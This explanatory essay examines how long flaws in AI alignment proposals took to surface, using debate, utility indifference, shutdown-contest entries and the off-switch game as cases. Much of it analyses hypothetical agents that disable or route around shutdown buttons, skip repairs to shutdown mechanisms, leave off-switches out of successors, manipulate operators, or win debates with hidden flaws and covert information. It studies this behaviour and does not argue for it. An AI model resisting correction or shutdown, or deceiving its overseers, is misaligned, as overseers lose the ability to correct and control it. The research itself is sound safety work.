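# How Long It Takes to Find the Flaws in AI Alignment Proposals

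## What counts as a lag, and two explanations for it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people in charge of them intend. Much of this research consists of proposals, each of which combines a method for building or training a system with an argument for why the result would be safe. Several proposals looked sound for months or years before anyone showed how they fail.

In May 2018, three OpenAI researchers proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, *AI safety via debate*). They hoped that honest arguments would win, so that the judge could assess questions too hard to check alone. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can often build a long false argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

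That took 31 months, and one of the two people who reported the flaw had helped write the proposal. One possible explanation is that too few people were looking, in which case money and recruitment could shorten such delays. Extra people would have helped much less if the flaw could only be found after other ideas had been developed, which is the second explanation.

### The terms

An *alignment proposal* is a method for making an AI system do what its overseers intend, specific enough that someone could show it is wrong. "Train the AI to be good" is too vague to qualify. Debate qualifies because Irving and colleagues gave the rules of the game and based the scheme on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

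A *failure mode* is a way that a system built according to the proposal would still behave badly. For example, a debater might learn to flatter the judge. A *counterexample* is narrower. It is a described case, real or hypothetical, in which the proposal's conditions hold but its promised result does not. An example would be one physics question on which the false answer keeps winning, even though the debaters are evenly matched and the judge is careful.

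The *first warning* is the earliest public statement that a given flaw might exist, whether or not anyone showed that it mattered. The *demonstration* is the argument, proof or experiment that showed the flaw to be real and serious. The line between them can be hard to draw. The OpenAI team that tested debate with human players wrote down in advance where they would draw it. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, February 2020) describes the ideal negative result as a crisp problem showing why debate cannot work for some class of questions. The team would also have accepted a single question and a dishonest strategy that reliably wins on it.

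*Lag*, without a qualifier, means the time from a proposal's publication to the demonstration of a flaw. A *repair* is a changed version of a proposal, meant to remove a demonstrated flaw. It counts as a new proposal, so its lag starts at its own publication.

### Which dates to subtract

The measured lag depends a lot on that last definition. In the 2018 debate paper, Irving and colleagues listed ten worries, and under one of them they asked whether an agent could slip in a statement with a hidden flaw that the other agent fails to point out. If that counts as the first warning, it came on the day of publication.

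In February 2020 Barnes and colleagues described the "long computation problem". The theory behind debate had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, but a real debater may know that a long argument is wrong and still be unable to find the bad step. By December, Barnes and Christiano claimed as new only that, in debates between people, a dishonest player could create this situation often and in a way that was hard to tell from honest play.

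Repairs came even later. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of computing steps. In June 2025 the same three researchers published another version, prover-estimator debate, which directly addresses obfuscated arguments.

| Starting point | End point | Interval |
|---|---|---|
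| Proposal, May 2018 | Worry about hidden flaws, in the same paper | none |
| Proposal, May 2018 | Long computation problem, February 2020 | 21 months |
| Long computation problem, February 2020 | Obfuscated arguments problem, December 2020 | 10 months |
| Proposal, May 2018 | Obfuscated arguments problem, December 2020 | 31 months |
| Proposal, May 2018 | Prover-estimator debate, June 2025 | 85 months |

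Someone could make the field look quick by picking the first row, or slow by picking the last. The demonstration is the better default because warnings are easy to make. A reader of the 2018 paper had ten worries to choose from and no good way to tell which would turn out to be serious. The first warning is still useful as evidence that a flaw was at least partly visible when the proposal came out.

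There is also a private record, which outsiders mostly can't see. Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had raised the general problem "several years ago", and they linked to a document as evidence, but a commenter on the post found that it appeared to be private. So people close to the work probably had a warning well before February 2020, but outsiders can't date it. They can check only public dates, which tend to be later than the first private warnings.

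### What the record leaves out

Any count of a proposal's flaws leaves out those nobody has found, and debate is again an example. In September 2026, 100 months after debate was proposed, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) described a different kind of limitation. A debater can win with accurate claims but select or slightly shade them so that the transcript carries information unrelated to the question. The verdict is correct, but the debater has also pursued another goal. A list of debate's flaws written the month before would have lacked this one. A month after that paper, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) appeared. Its title recalls the first worry on the 2018 list, that human judges favour what they already believe.

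Leaving out the undiscovered flaws makes lags look shorter than they are, possibly by a lot. Imagine that flaws take ten years to find on average, with the same chance of discovery in every year, and that someone surveys the field eight years after the proposals appeared. About 55% of the flaws will have turned up by then. The average lag among those is roughly three and a half years, and the surveyor, who sees only those, will underestimate the true figure by a factor of nearly three. (The ten years are made up. The direction of the error is not.)

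A long period without a reported flaw is therefore weak evidence that a proposal works. Filan (2021) asked Barnes in an interview how anyone could trust a debate protocol merely because people had failed to break it. Barnes did not expect to be able to give strong assurance on that basis, and hoped instead for principled arguments that rule out whole classes of dishonest strategy.

The other difficulty is that famous proposals attract more scrutiny. OpenAI tested debate with a research team, paid contractors and months of trial debates. A proposal that gets four comments on a forum may appear free of flaws for a decade because nobody tried to break it. Counting known flaws per proposal would measure fame at least as much as soundness.

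Fame also distorts the sample in the opposite direction. A proposal that someone refutes within a week rarely becomes well known, so the cases people remember tend to be ones that held up for a while. Historians of technology have a similar problem. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Roots of Progress points out that an invention without a market may never reach the history books, and gives the example of the Korean movable-type press that came before Gutenberg.

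These errors bias the estimated lag in different directions, and there's no obvious way to work out how far they cancel, so an average over a handful of well-known cases would be of little use. It is more useful to ask of each case what the person who found the flaw had that earlier readers lacked.

### Thin attention

One possible explanation for the lag is that finding a flaw takes nothing more than time to look. On this account, few people are qualified to critique an alignment proposal and even fewer do, so a flaw that any of them could have found goes unnoticed.

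Suppose $n$ people read a proposal closely and each has an independent chance $p$ of spotting a given flaw in a year. The chance that none of them spots it that year is $(1-p)^n$. Take $p$ to be 5%, an illustrative figure, and $n$ to be eight, the number of people Barnes and Christiano name as having done the work or given substantial help with it. The chance that all eight miss the flaw that year is then about two in three. With eighty readers, the chance that all of them miss it is less than 2%.

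The formula depends heavily on the readers being independent. Eighty readers who learned the subject from the same few essays will tend to miss the same flaws, so the extra seventy-two will add less than the formula implies. But if too little attention is the main cause of delay, more readers should find flaws sooner, and a funder could pay for them.

### Sequential understanding

The other account is that at first nobody could have found the flaw, because seeing it takes a concept, a theorem or an experiment that did not exist yet. In the formula, $p$ is zero for everyone until the missing piece arrives, and then $n$ makes no difference. If the piece arrives $s$ years after the proposal, the expected lag is roughly

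$$s + \frac{1}{np}.$$

Adding readers shortens the second term but doesn't change $s$. With the figures above, the second term is two and a half years for eight readers and three months for eighty. Both explanations can be true of the same flaw, in which case the disagreement is about which term is larger.

Many inventions had to wait for other technologies. Builders could not put up skyscrapers until cheap steel girders were available, as Roots of Progress notes, and more architects would not have helped much. Bicycles needed precision machining for their gears and chains.

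The best-known version of this idea for AI came in 2022 from Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. His toy model starts from a guess that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are *parallel research*, which many people can divide among themselves and do at once. This work comes in five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish it in five years. Soares also gave a more realistic case in which 1,800 people work for ten years, but only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. That also comes to 900 person-years of correct work.

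The remaining 100 person-years fall into four chunks of 25 years each. Researchers can work on them in parallel, but each chunk is *serial research time*, meaning calendar time that extra researchers cannot shorten because each step depends on the result of the one before.

Each doubling of the field halves the time at first: 10 people need 100 years to do 1,000 person-years of work, 20 need 50, and 40 need 25. In the field of 40, four people take one serial chunk each and the other 36 take five short chunks each, so everyone finishes at the end of year 25. With 80 people, the short chunks are finished sooner, but then most of the field has nothing left to do while four researchers work on the serial chunks until year 25. Even 10,000 people could not finish the work earlier, because each serial chunk would still take 25 years.

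In Soares's model, if AI as capable as people is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal. This holds even if the field completes all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange, because only 24 calendar years remain and the model requires 25.

Soares presented all these figures as a toy model and said his real picture was more complicated, though he also thought 25 years was fairly fast for serial work. He was writing about *solving* alignment, in an argument against research that speeds up AI. Applying his model to the discovery of flaws assumes that seeing why a proposal fails requires the same slow building of concepts as making one that works. That is doubtful in general, because a single counterexample can refute a proposal, and a clever reader can sometimes find one in an afternoon.

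His division of the work carries over better. He put observing the behaviour of existing systems near the parallel end and finding the right concepts near the serial end. He has argued separately that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding people to one person's line of work speeds it up only a little. Such a limit need not be absolute, either. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, which deals with technological growth once machines do the research, separates a hard constraint, which prevents an explosion of growth, from a soft one, which only slows it. The real constraints may well be soft, unlike the hard one at year 25 in the toy model.

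### What each explanation predicts

The best way to tell which explanation fits a case is to look at what the demonstration of the flaw relied on. If the delay came from a lack of attention, a competent reader could have written the demonstration in the week the proposal appeared, using only what was already in print, whereas a demonstration delayed by a lack of understanding will rely on something newer, such as a definition from a later paper or an experiment on a model that nobody had trained yet.

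The two explanations also predict different results when many people look for flaws. If flaws go unnoticed because too few people are looking, a prize or a burst of publicity should expose them within weeks, and some of the finders should be newcomers with no special tools. If finding the important flaw requires an idea nobody has had yet, a prize should produce many variations on known objections, and the flaw should be found later, perhaps by several people at once when the idea arrives. If a large, motivated group missed a flaw and a small group then found it using a new concept, that would be strong evidence for sequential understanding.

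The gap between first warning and demonstration needs more careful interpretation. If years pass with nothing published after a precise public warning, that suggests nobody followed it up, but if the warning was vague, researchers may have spent those years working out what it meant.

The few facts given so far about debate fit both explanations. Irving and colleagues stated in 2018 that they allowed their models arbitrary computing power, so a reader could have attacked that assumption at once. But Barnes and colleagues came to the long computation problem only after dealing with evasive debaters and then with ambiguous wording, and the earlier failures may have hidden the later one.

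In hindsight, thin attention seems the likelier explanation, because almost any flaw looks findable once somebody has explained it. A missing idea can also be late because hardly anyone was working on it. In that case, extra readers of the proposal would have changed nothing, but extra researchers elsewhere in the field might have made $s$ smaller.

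## Utility indifference: making an agent accept its off switch (2010–2015)

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote a five-page report on how to keep an AI from interfering with its own off switch. According to the Arbital encyclopedia article *Utility indifference*, his method was the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility, which means that an agent doesn't resist when its overseers correct it or shut it down. About four years later, Armstrong co-wrote a paper describing the method's serious flaws.

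### Why an agent would resist

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An agent that runs a factory might expect a utility of 10 if it keeps working and 1 if its operators press a shutdown button, and see a 50% chance of a press. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of 5.5. Disabling it has an expected utility of 10, minus any utility lost in the process, so the agent will disable the button if that loss is less than 4.5.

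Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can usually do more for that goal while it is running. Telling the agent that it has the wrong goal doesn't help. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues considered an agent that maximises one utility function and learns that its programmers meant to give it another. The agent still judges a change to the intended function by its current one, and by that standard the change is bad.

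"Corrigibility" also considers two obvious remedies and finds both inadequate. The first is to penalise the agent for deceiving its programmers, but the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition misses. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, an idea that the off-switch game later developed. An agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, but unsure what produces it, would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

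Another remedy is a fixed reward for shutting down. If the reward is 1, the factory agent resists. If it is 12, the agent gains when the button is pressed, and if it can't reach the button, it might do something harmful so that people press it. A reward of exactly 10 works until circumstances change. If the factory wins a large contract and the agent now expects 50 from carrying on, it again has a reason to disable the button.

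### Armstrong's correction term

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted the AI to ignore all three, without anyone having to understand the rest of its goals.

His device was a random event $X$, such as a quantum measurement, wired so that the result $X=1$ almost certainly sets off the explosives. Where the result is 0, the AI keeps its original utility $u$. Where it is 1, the AI gets a new utility

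$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

Here $\omega$ is a possible world, and $E_1$ and $E_0$ are the sets of worlds that share its history up to the measurement and in which the result is 1 or 0, respectively. $U$ is the average utility within each set. The formula subtracts the utility the AI expected if the result was 1 and adds the utility it expected if the result was 0, so both results are worth the same on average. Armstrong proved that until the measurement, an AI maximising $v$ makes the same decisions whatever the probability of $X=1$.

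Soares and colleagues rewrote the idea for a shutdown button. Their agent takes an action $a$, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts once more. Its programmers supply a normal utility function $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown function $U_S$. With no press, the agent gets $U_N$. With a press, it gets $U_S + f(a)$, where

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

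For the factory agent, $f = 10 - 1 = 9$. A press is worth $1 + 9 = 10$, the same as no press, so the agent won't give up even 0.01 utility to block the button. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because $f$ depends only on the earlier action and adding a constant to $U_S$ doesn't change which final action scores highest. If the large contract comes in, $f$ rises to 49 and a press is still worth the same as no press.

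The algebra also implies that the agent chooses its first action exactly as if it were maximising $U_N$ and were certain that nobody would ever press the button, because both cases are worth whatever it expects with no press. This is both why the agent leaves the button alone and where all the flaws come from.

### The flaws

Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a solution. The agent should shut down when its shutdown button is pressed, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. The correction term clearly meets the first requirement but has trouble with the other four.

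In the first case, maintenance, the part of the factory agent that carries out a shutdown is wearing out, and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.01. $U_S$ assigns −100 to a button press that fails to stop the agent, which seems to give the agent a strong reason to make the repair.

| Choice | No press | Press, before correction | Correction | Press, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
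| Repair | 9.99 | 1 | 8.99 | 9.99 |
| Skip the repair | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent skips the repair. The worse the failed shutdown would be, the more the correction adds to compensate, so replacing −100 with −1,000,000 doesn't change the agent's choice. Soares and colleagues proved the general result that the agent will accept an arbitrarily large loss in $U_S$ for any gain in $U_N$.

Utility indifference also gives an agent no reason to build successors that shut down on command. In the paper's example, an agent on a construction project writes the software that will control the heavy machinery. Writing code that makes the machinery stop on command takes a little effort, say 0.01 again. The calculation is the same as in the table, so the agent leaves the code out. An agent that rewrote itself would leave out its own shutdown routine for the same reason.

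The third flaw is stranger. Suppose the factory agent's 10 is an average over a coin toss, with 20 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the only worlds without a press are worlds where the coin landed heads, so the expected utility with no press becomes 20. The correction becomes $20 - 1 = 19$, and a shutdown after tails is worth $1 + 19 = 20$. By the agent's reckoning, the arm has doubled the value of its situation, though the coin is as fair as before and the agent will now shut down half the time. (In the paper the prizes are 10 and 0, and the arm raises the value from 5 to 10.)

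Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news", after the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of a decision theory that recommends actions because they would be good signs. An agent that can't reach its button could commit to behaving destructively after every disappointing result, so that people shut it down. Conversely, if the operators would press the button after an outcome that $U_N$ rates very highly, the agent has reason to change the operators.

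They thought counterfactual reasoning might solve the news problem, by asking what would happen if nobody pressed the switch, with the coin held fixed. The problem with successors seemed harder. An agent that behaves exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser before a press can't use any resources to keep itself easy to shut down, because a $U_N$ maximiser wouldn't. They didn't know how much it *should* use. Giving shutdown absolute priority wouldn't work, since the agent might then devote large amounts of resources to checking and rechecking its own off switch.

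Armstrong had by then revised his method. According to *Corrigibility*, the version in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) avoids the successor problem. It still left agents acting on false beliefs and taking bad gambles.

### Who could have seen them sooner

*Corrigibility* came out on 18 October 2014 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014), three months before the workshop by which it is usually dated. Armstrong's report is dated only by year, so the lag between the two is 45 to 58 months. Armstrong was one of *Corrigibility*'s four co-authors. The Arbital article credits the argument about lost shutdown functions to two of the others, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, so Armstrong may have done less to find the flaws than the author list suggests.

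Armstrong's 2010 proposal contains the first warning. In its final section, on AIs that redesign themselves, he granted that such an AI might not keep its indifference and called for great care. He didn't identify the mechanism, which is that the correction compensates the agent for the utility it loses.

Readers came closer in the comments on Armstrong's forum post about the idea, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. One mentioned in passing an AI that creates "minions" and forgets that they need to stop too, but thought this didn't matter because people could switch the machine off and reconfigure it.

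Another reader proposed a scenario in which the AI buys a lottery ticket and arranges for its own death if the ticket loses, so that it survives only in worlds where it won. This is essentially the same as the coin and the arm example. Armstrong replied that his formula compares only worlds with the same history up to the measurement, and by then the ticket has already lost in both. The reader accepted this.

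Armstrong was right that the objection didn't apply to his own report, because a quantum measurement doesn't depend on lottery tickets. But it did apply to the button in *Corrigibility*, because people press buttons in response to what they see, and the paper's formula averages over everything that might happen after the agent's action, including coin tosses.

On balance, the delay looks like the result of too little attention. The 2014 proofs use conditional expectations and a few lines of algebra, all of which were available in 2010, and somebody had the right example and dropped it. Few people seem to have been looking. Whoever posted *Utility Indifference 2010 by FHI researcher* did so after noticing that LessWrong, the main forum for discussing this kind of work, had not yet linked to the report. The only thing missing was a model with a human-operated button and a list of what the agent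 should do about it. Writing that down took some thought but didn't depend on any other discovery.

### Attempts at repair

Several repairs failed quickly. Arbital describes one in which the agent weighs $U_N$ and $U_S$ in fixed proportions, say 75 to 25, whatever the real chance of a press. The agent then gains nothing by changing that chance. But if an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. Because the agent's calculation always gives a press a probability of 25%, it now also gives the asteroid a 25% chance of hitting.

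Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried requiring the agent's assumed probability of a button press to match the real one. In the simplest version, there may be no matching probability. If the agent assumes a 10% chance of a press, it ties the button to the asteroid hitting, which makes the real chance 99%. If it assumes 99%, it ties the button to the asteroid missing, which makes the real chance 1%. Their actual proposal cut the causal link between the button and everything that might influence it. The article expressed the suspicion that such an agent would misbehave because it could end up giving the actual world a probability near zero.

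Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had more success with an easier problem. They showed that some standard learning algorithms don't learn to avoid interruptions, because they value each situation as if the agent could always take the best next step. But their agents can't modify themselves, so the result doesn't address whether an agent would keep its button.

In 2019, Koen Holtman addressed the harder version in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, which describes a safety layer for agents that can reason about changing their own utility functions. He proved that the layer meets six requirements, five of them from the 2015 paper, provided that the agent's universe is not "hostile", meaning that it contains no force strong enough to break the layer. He also simplified the button so that any press stops the agent, even one caused by a falling rock, because he didn't trust a learned system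 to tell rocks from people in an emergency.

It is disputed whether this settles the problem. In a comment on *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, Holtman wrote that the technical side of corrigibility was mostly solved and that the real open problem was policy, meaning getting companies to use the methods. He thought the 2015 paper had started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. He also wrote that almost nobody was working on it, which makes the lack of a published refutation less reassuring. The proofs are about agents with a definite utility function and a world model that clearly represents the button. Developers who train a large neural network can't install either by hand, so they may not know how to build such an agent even if every theorem is correct.

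### The shutdown contest

Holtman was commenting on the announcement of two contests run by AI Alignment Awards. One was on the shutdown problem and the other on goal misgeneralization, which is when a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The organisers knew of only a handful of serious attempts at either problem. They asked for entries of about 500 words, offered up to $100,000 and said that their main audience was people new to alignment. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, gave $75,000 for the shutdown contest.

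The deadline slipped to May 2023. On 13 July, Akash (2023) reported in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* that the two contests had received 118 entries in total, but did not say how many were about shutdown. Four shutdown entries won prizes totaling $39,000.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for an impossibility proof about two conditions that sound reasonable for an agent that should not care whether its off switch is pressed. Under *sane pure bets*, if two plans carry the same chance of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher average utility. Under *weak indifference*, the agent prefers one plan to another if it is better both when the switch is pressed and when it is not. Snyder used a choice among four plans to show that no agent can satisfy both conditions without having circular preferences. The numbers below are invented, but they have the structure he describes.

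| Plan | Chance of a press | Utility given a press | Utility given no press | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Weak indifference requires ranking A above B, because A is better whether or not the switch is pressed. Sane pure bets requires ranking B above C. Weak indifference also requires ranking C above D, and sane pure bets requires ranking D above A, so the ranking is circular.

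The table also shows the flaw in the correction term. An agent that uses it considers only the "no press" column, so it picks A over D even though both have the same chance of a press and D is worth far more on average. This violates the sane pure bets condition. Soares, one of the judges, expected the result to be useful for testing future proposals, because people can ask anyone with a new design which condition it breaks.

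Snyder's proof uses only ideas that were already available in 2010. It appeared in 2023, through a contest aimed at newcomers, as we would expect if few people had been studying the problem.

The two $6,000 entries were further from Armstrong's problem. Elliot Nelson suggested making shutdown informative, so that an agent unsure of its objective might accept being switched off if it expected to come back with better beliefs. That incentive goes away once the agent is certain. Ethan Perez and three co-authors used language models to write tests for other language models. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, they found, among other things, that more training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. This finding has little bearing on indifference, but it concerned systems that people were using rather than imaginary agents.

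### Agents with incomplete preferences

The top shutdown prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. His entry presented theorems about why the problem is hard and proposed a way around them.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the theorems in their later form. Thornley imagines an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The first theorem is that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. The second is that an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. The third is that the more an agent cares about later results, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later.

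Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents than the 2015 results, which covered agents that maximise expected utility. He meant the theorems' conditions as a checklist. A safe agent has to break at least one, so researchers can look for conditions that a useful agent could do without. On a first look, he found none that was clearly both feasible and helpful to break.

Thornley's contest entry had picked *completeness* as the most promising candidate. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. A small change in the value of either option is enough to upset exact indifference. With the correction term, the factory agent is indifferent between a long run worth 10 and an early shutdown worth $1 + 9$, but if the long run is worth 10.01, the agent prefers it unless the correction changes too. Thornley instead proposed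 a *preferential gap*, in which the agent has no preference between the long run and the early shutdown, and still has none when the long run is worth 10.01 or 11. People have gaps like this between two very different careers, when an extra hundred pounds a year wouldn't decide the choice. Because the agent doesn't have to be kept exactly indifferent, it needs no correction term, and so nothing compensates it for a broken button.

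A gap alone wouldn't stop the agent from tampering with the button arbitrarily, so Thornley added principles for choosing between gambles. Roughly, the agent compares the gambles separately for each time at which shutdown might come. If blocking the button means losing 0.01, the agent is worse off no matter when shutdown comes, so it refuses.

To train an agent to have these gaps, he suggested putting it in the same environment many times and rewarding it most for choosing the long run and the short one about equally often. He argued that developers could also train such agents to maintain the button, build only subagents that people can shut down, and avoid managing the news.

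One objection is that incomplete preferences can leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose it has a long run worth 10. It has no preference between that and an early shutdown, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the early shutdown and a long run worth 9, so it may swap again and end up with 9 when it could have kept 10. The usual reply is that the agent can remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse. That works, but training would have to instil this extra rule. Soares, commenting as a judge, wanted the consequences of breaking the standard axioms explored in much more depth.

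Snyder's table suggests another drawback of Thornley's agents. Choosing separately for each shutdown time closely resembles weak indifference, so the agents presumably give up sane pure bets. They would have no preference between A and D, and might settle for an average of 2 when 9 was available. Their usefulness will depend on how often real tasks present choices like this.

Thornley acknowledged in the entry that it might be hard to train a general enough aversion to managing the news, and that an agent might lose its gaps as it became more capable. He called the training method speculative, but said it was safe and would take few resources to try. The doubt about capability seems the most serious, because Armstrong ended his 2010 report with the same worry, that a self-improving system may not keep the property its designers gave it.

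The day after the results, Ryan Carey commented on Akash's post that corrigibility isn't quite what a safety guarantee needs. He argued instead for shutdown instructability, a property that starts from obedience to an instruction to shut down. But Nayebi (2026), a workshop paper from that January, still starts from the five requirements in *Corrigibility*.

By October 2026, Thornley's proposal had gone 39 months without a known flaw, counting from July 2023. That is longer than the 31 months between the debate proposal and the obfuscated arguments problem, but Armstrong's scheme had looked sound for more than 39 months before its flaws came out.

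## The off-switch game: deference from uncertainty (2016–2017)

Armstrong's correction term compensates an agent for what it loses when someone presses the button. In November 2016, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a scheme meant to make the press useful to the agent instead, because a robot that isn't sure what its owner wants can learn from her decision to switch it off. A critic demonstrated the scheme's main flaw nine months later, whereas Armstrong's had lasted at least five times as long.

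### A game with a shared goal

The scheme rests on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards and works out how to act. In inverse reinforcement learning, it watches someone act and infers what that person was trying to get. CIRL makes this a game between a human and a robot that share one reward, though only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function, and updates it as it watches the human act. Researchers now often call these games assistance games.

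*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the question of shutdown to a single round. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, who knows $U$, though the robot doesn't. The robot can act immediately and bypass the switch, which yields $U$; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

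A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is therefore worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, and the better of the other two moves is worth $\max(E[U],0)$. Waiting is never worth less, because $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0. It is worth strictly more if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of $6 - 4 = 2$. Deferring to a perfect judge has an expected value of 6, because she allows the action when it is worth +10 and blocks it when it is worth −10, making the outcome 0 instead.

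The robot gains from waiting only because her decision depends on $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that the button press in *Corrigibility* was in effect random. If the human allowed the action 70% of the time regardless of its value, waiting would be worth only $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

People also make mistakes. If the human errs with probability $e$, deferring is worth $6(1-e) - 4e = 6 - 10e$. That is 5 when she errs a tenth of the time, but at $e = 0.4$ it falls to 2, which is no better than acting. A more confident robot stops deferring at a lower error rate. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth $9.5 - 10e$, so acting is better once the error rate exceeds 5%. In this example, the robot defers only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot itself.

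Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't regard this as a defect in itself. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also used a more forgiving model of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The human allows the action with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less rational human. With $\beta = 5$, she errs about 12% of the time when $U$ is 10 or −10, and about 45% of the time when it is 1 or −1.

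If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the next best move is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what her judgement adds, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. But designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because that would make it useless, and the loss of usefulness is worse when the robot has many actions to choose from.

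### What the authors had conceded

These results assume that the true $U$ is among the possibilities the robot considers and that the robot interprets the human's behaviour correctly. Three of the four authors, with Smitha Milli, examined these assumptions in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (May 2017). They found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model leaves out some of what the human cares about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant features.

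In the June 2017 revision of the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left model misspecification, meaning errors in the robot's own assumptions, to future work. They also pointed out that the human's press of the switch was the only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, they wrote, it might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Another version ends with the concern that the robot might manipulate the human, though they expected their approach to avoid this.

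The proposers gave the first warnings within about seven months, but they hadn't shown how bad the damage could be or whether a simple fix would limit it.

### Carey's sign error

MIRI (2017) announced a reply on 31 August, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), by Ryan Carey, then an assistant research fellow at the institute. Carey used a version of the game from *Should Robots be Obedient?*, in which the human recommends actions and the robot decides whether to follow them, and added a chance that the programmers had made a mistake.

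His robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and believes the gamble is worth $2 + 52\theta$.

A faulty robot rates the gamble above the safe option whatever the value of $\theta$. Telling it to stop can't change its decision, because it assumes that the human acts at random up to 1% of the time and can explain the instruction only as one of those random acts. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, it takes the gamble and loses 50. Those cases subtract 2.5 from the expected value of a game in which nobody can win more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever she does.

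Carey then tried the obvious patches.

| Set-up | What a faulty robot does | Expected value to the human, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Button added, robot decides whether to obey | Ignores it | Negative |
| Obedience hard-coded | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can go round the button | Goes round it | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as do the working robots | 0 |
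| The same, with a form of utility indifference, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, and avoiding the button pays a little | Goes round it | Negative |

The 0.9 comes from ordering the safe option and then a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe option and earns 1, while a faulty one heads for the gamble but stops when the button is pressed. The last two rows differ only in whether the robot can gain slightly by avoiding the button, for example by reusing its parts. Carey thought a small gain was just as likely as a small loss.

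Carey also broke a safeguard that the Berkeley group had proposed, called *policy mixing*. The robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, then checks how well its model predicted the human's choices. If the model did badly, the robot defers from then on. Carey imagined a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one, gives both the same label and always carries out the bad one. It sees the human choose that label every time, so it scores its predictions as perfect and passes the check. After the trial period, it does the bad action for ever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

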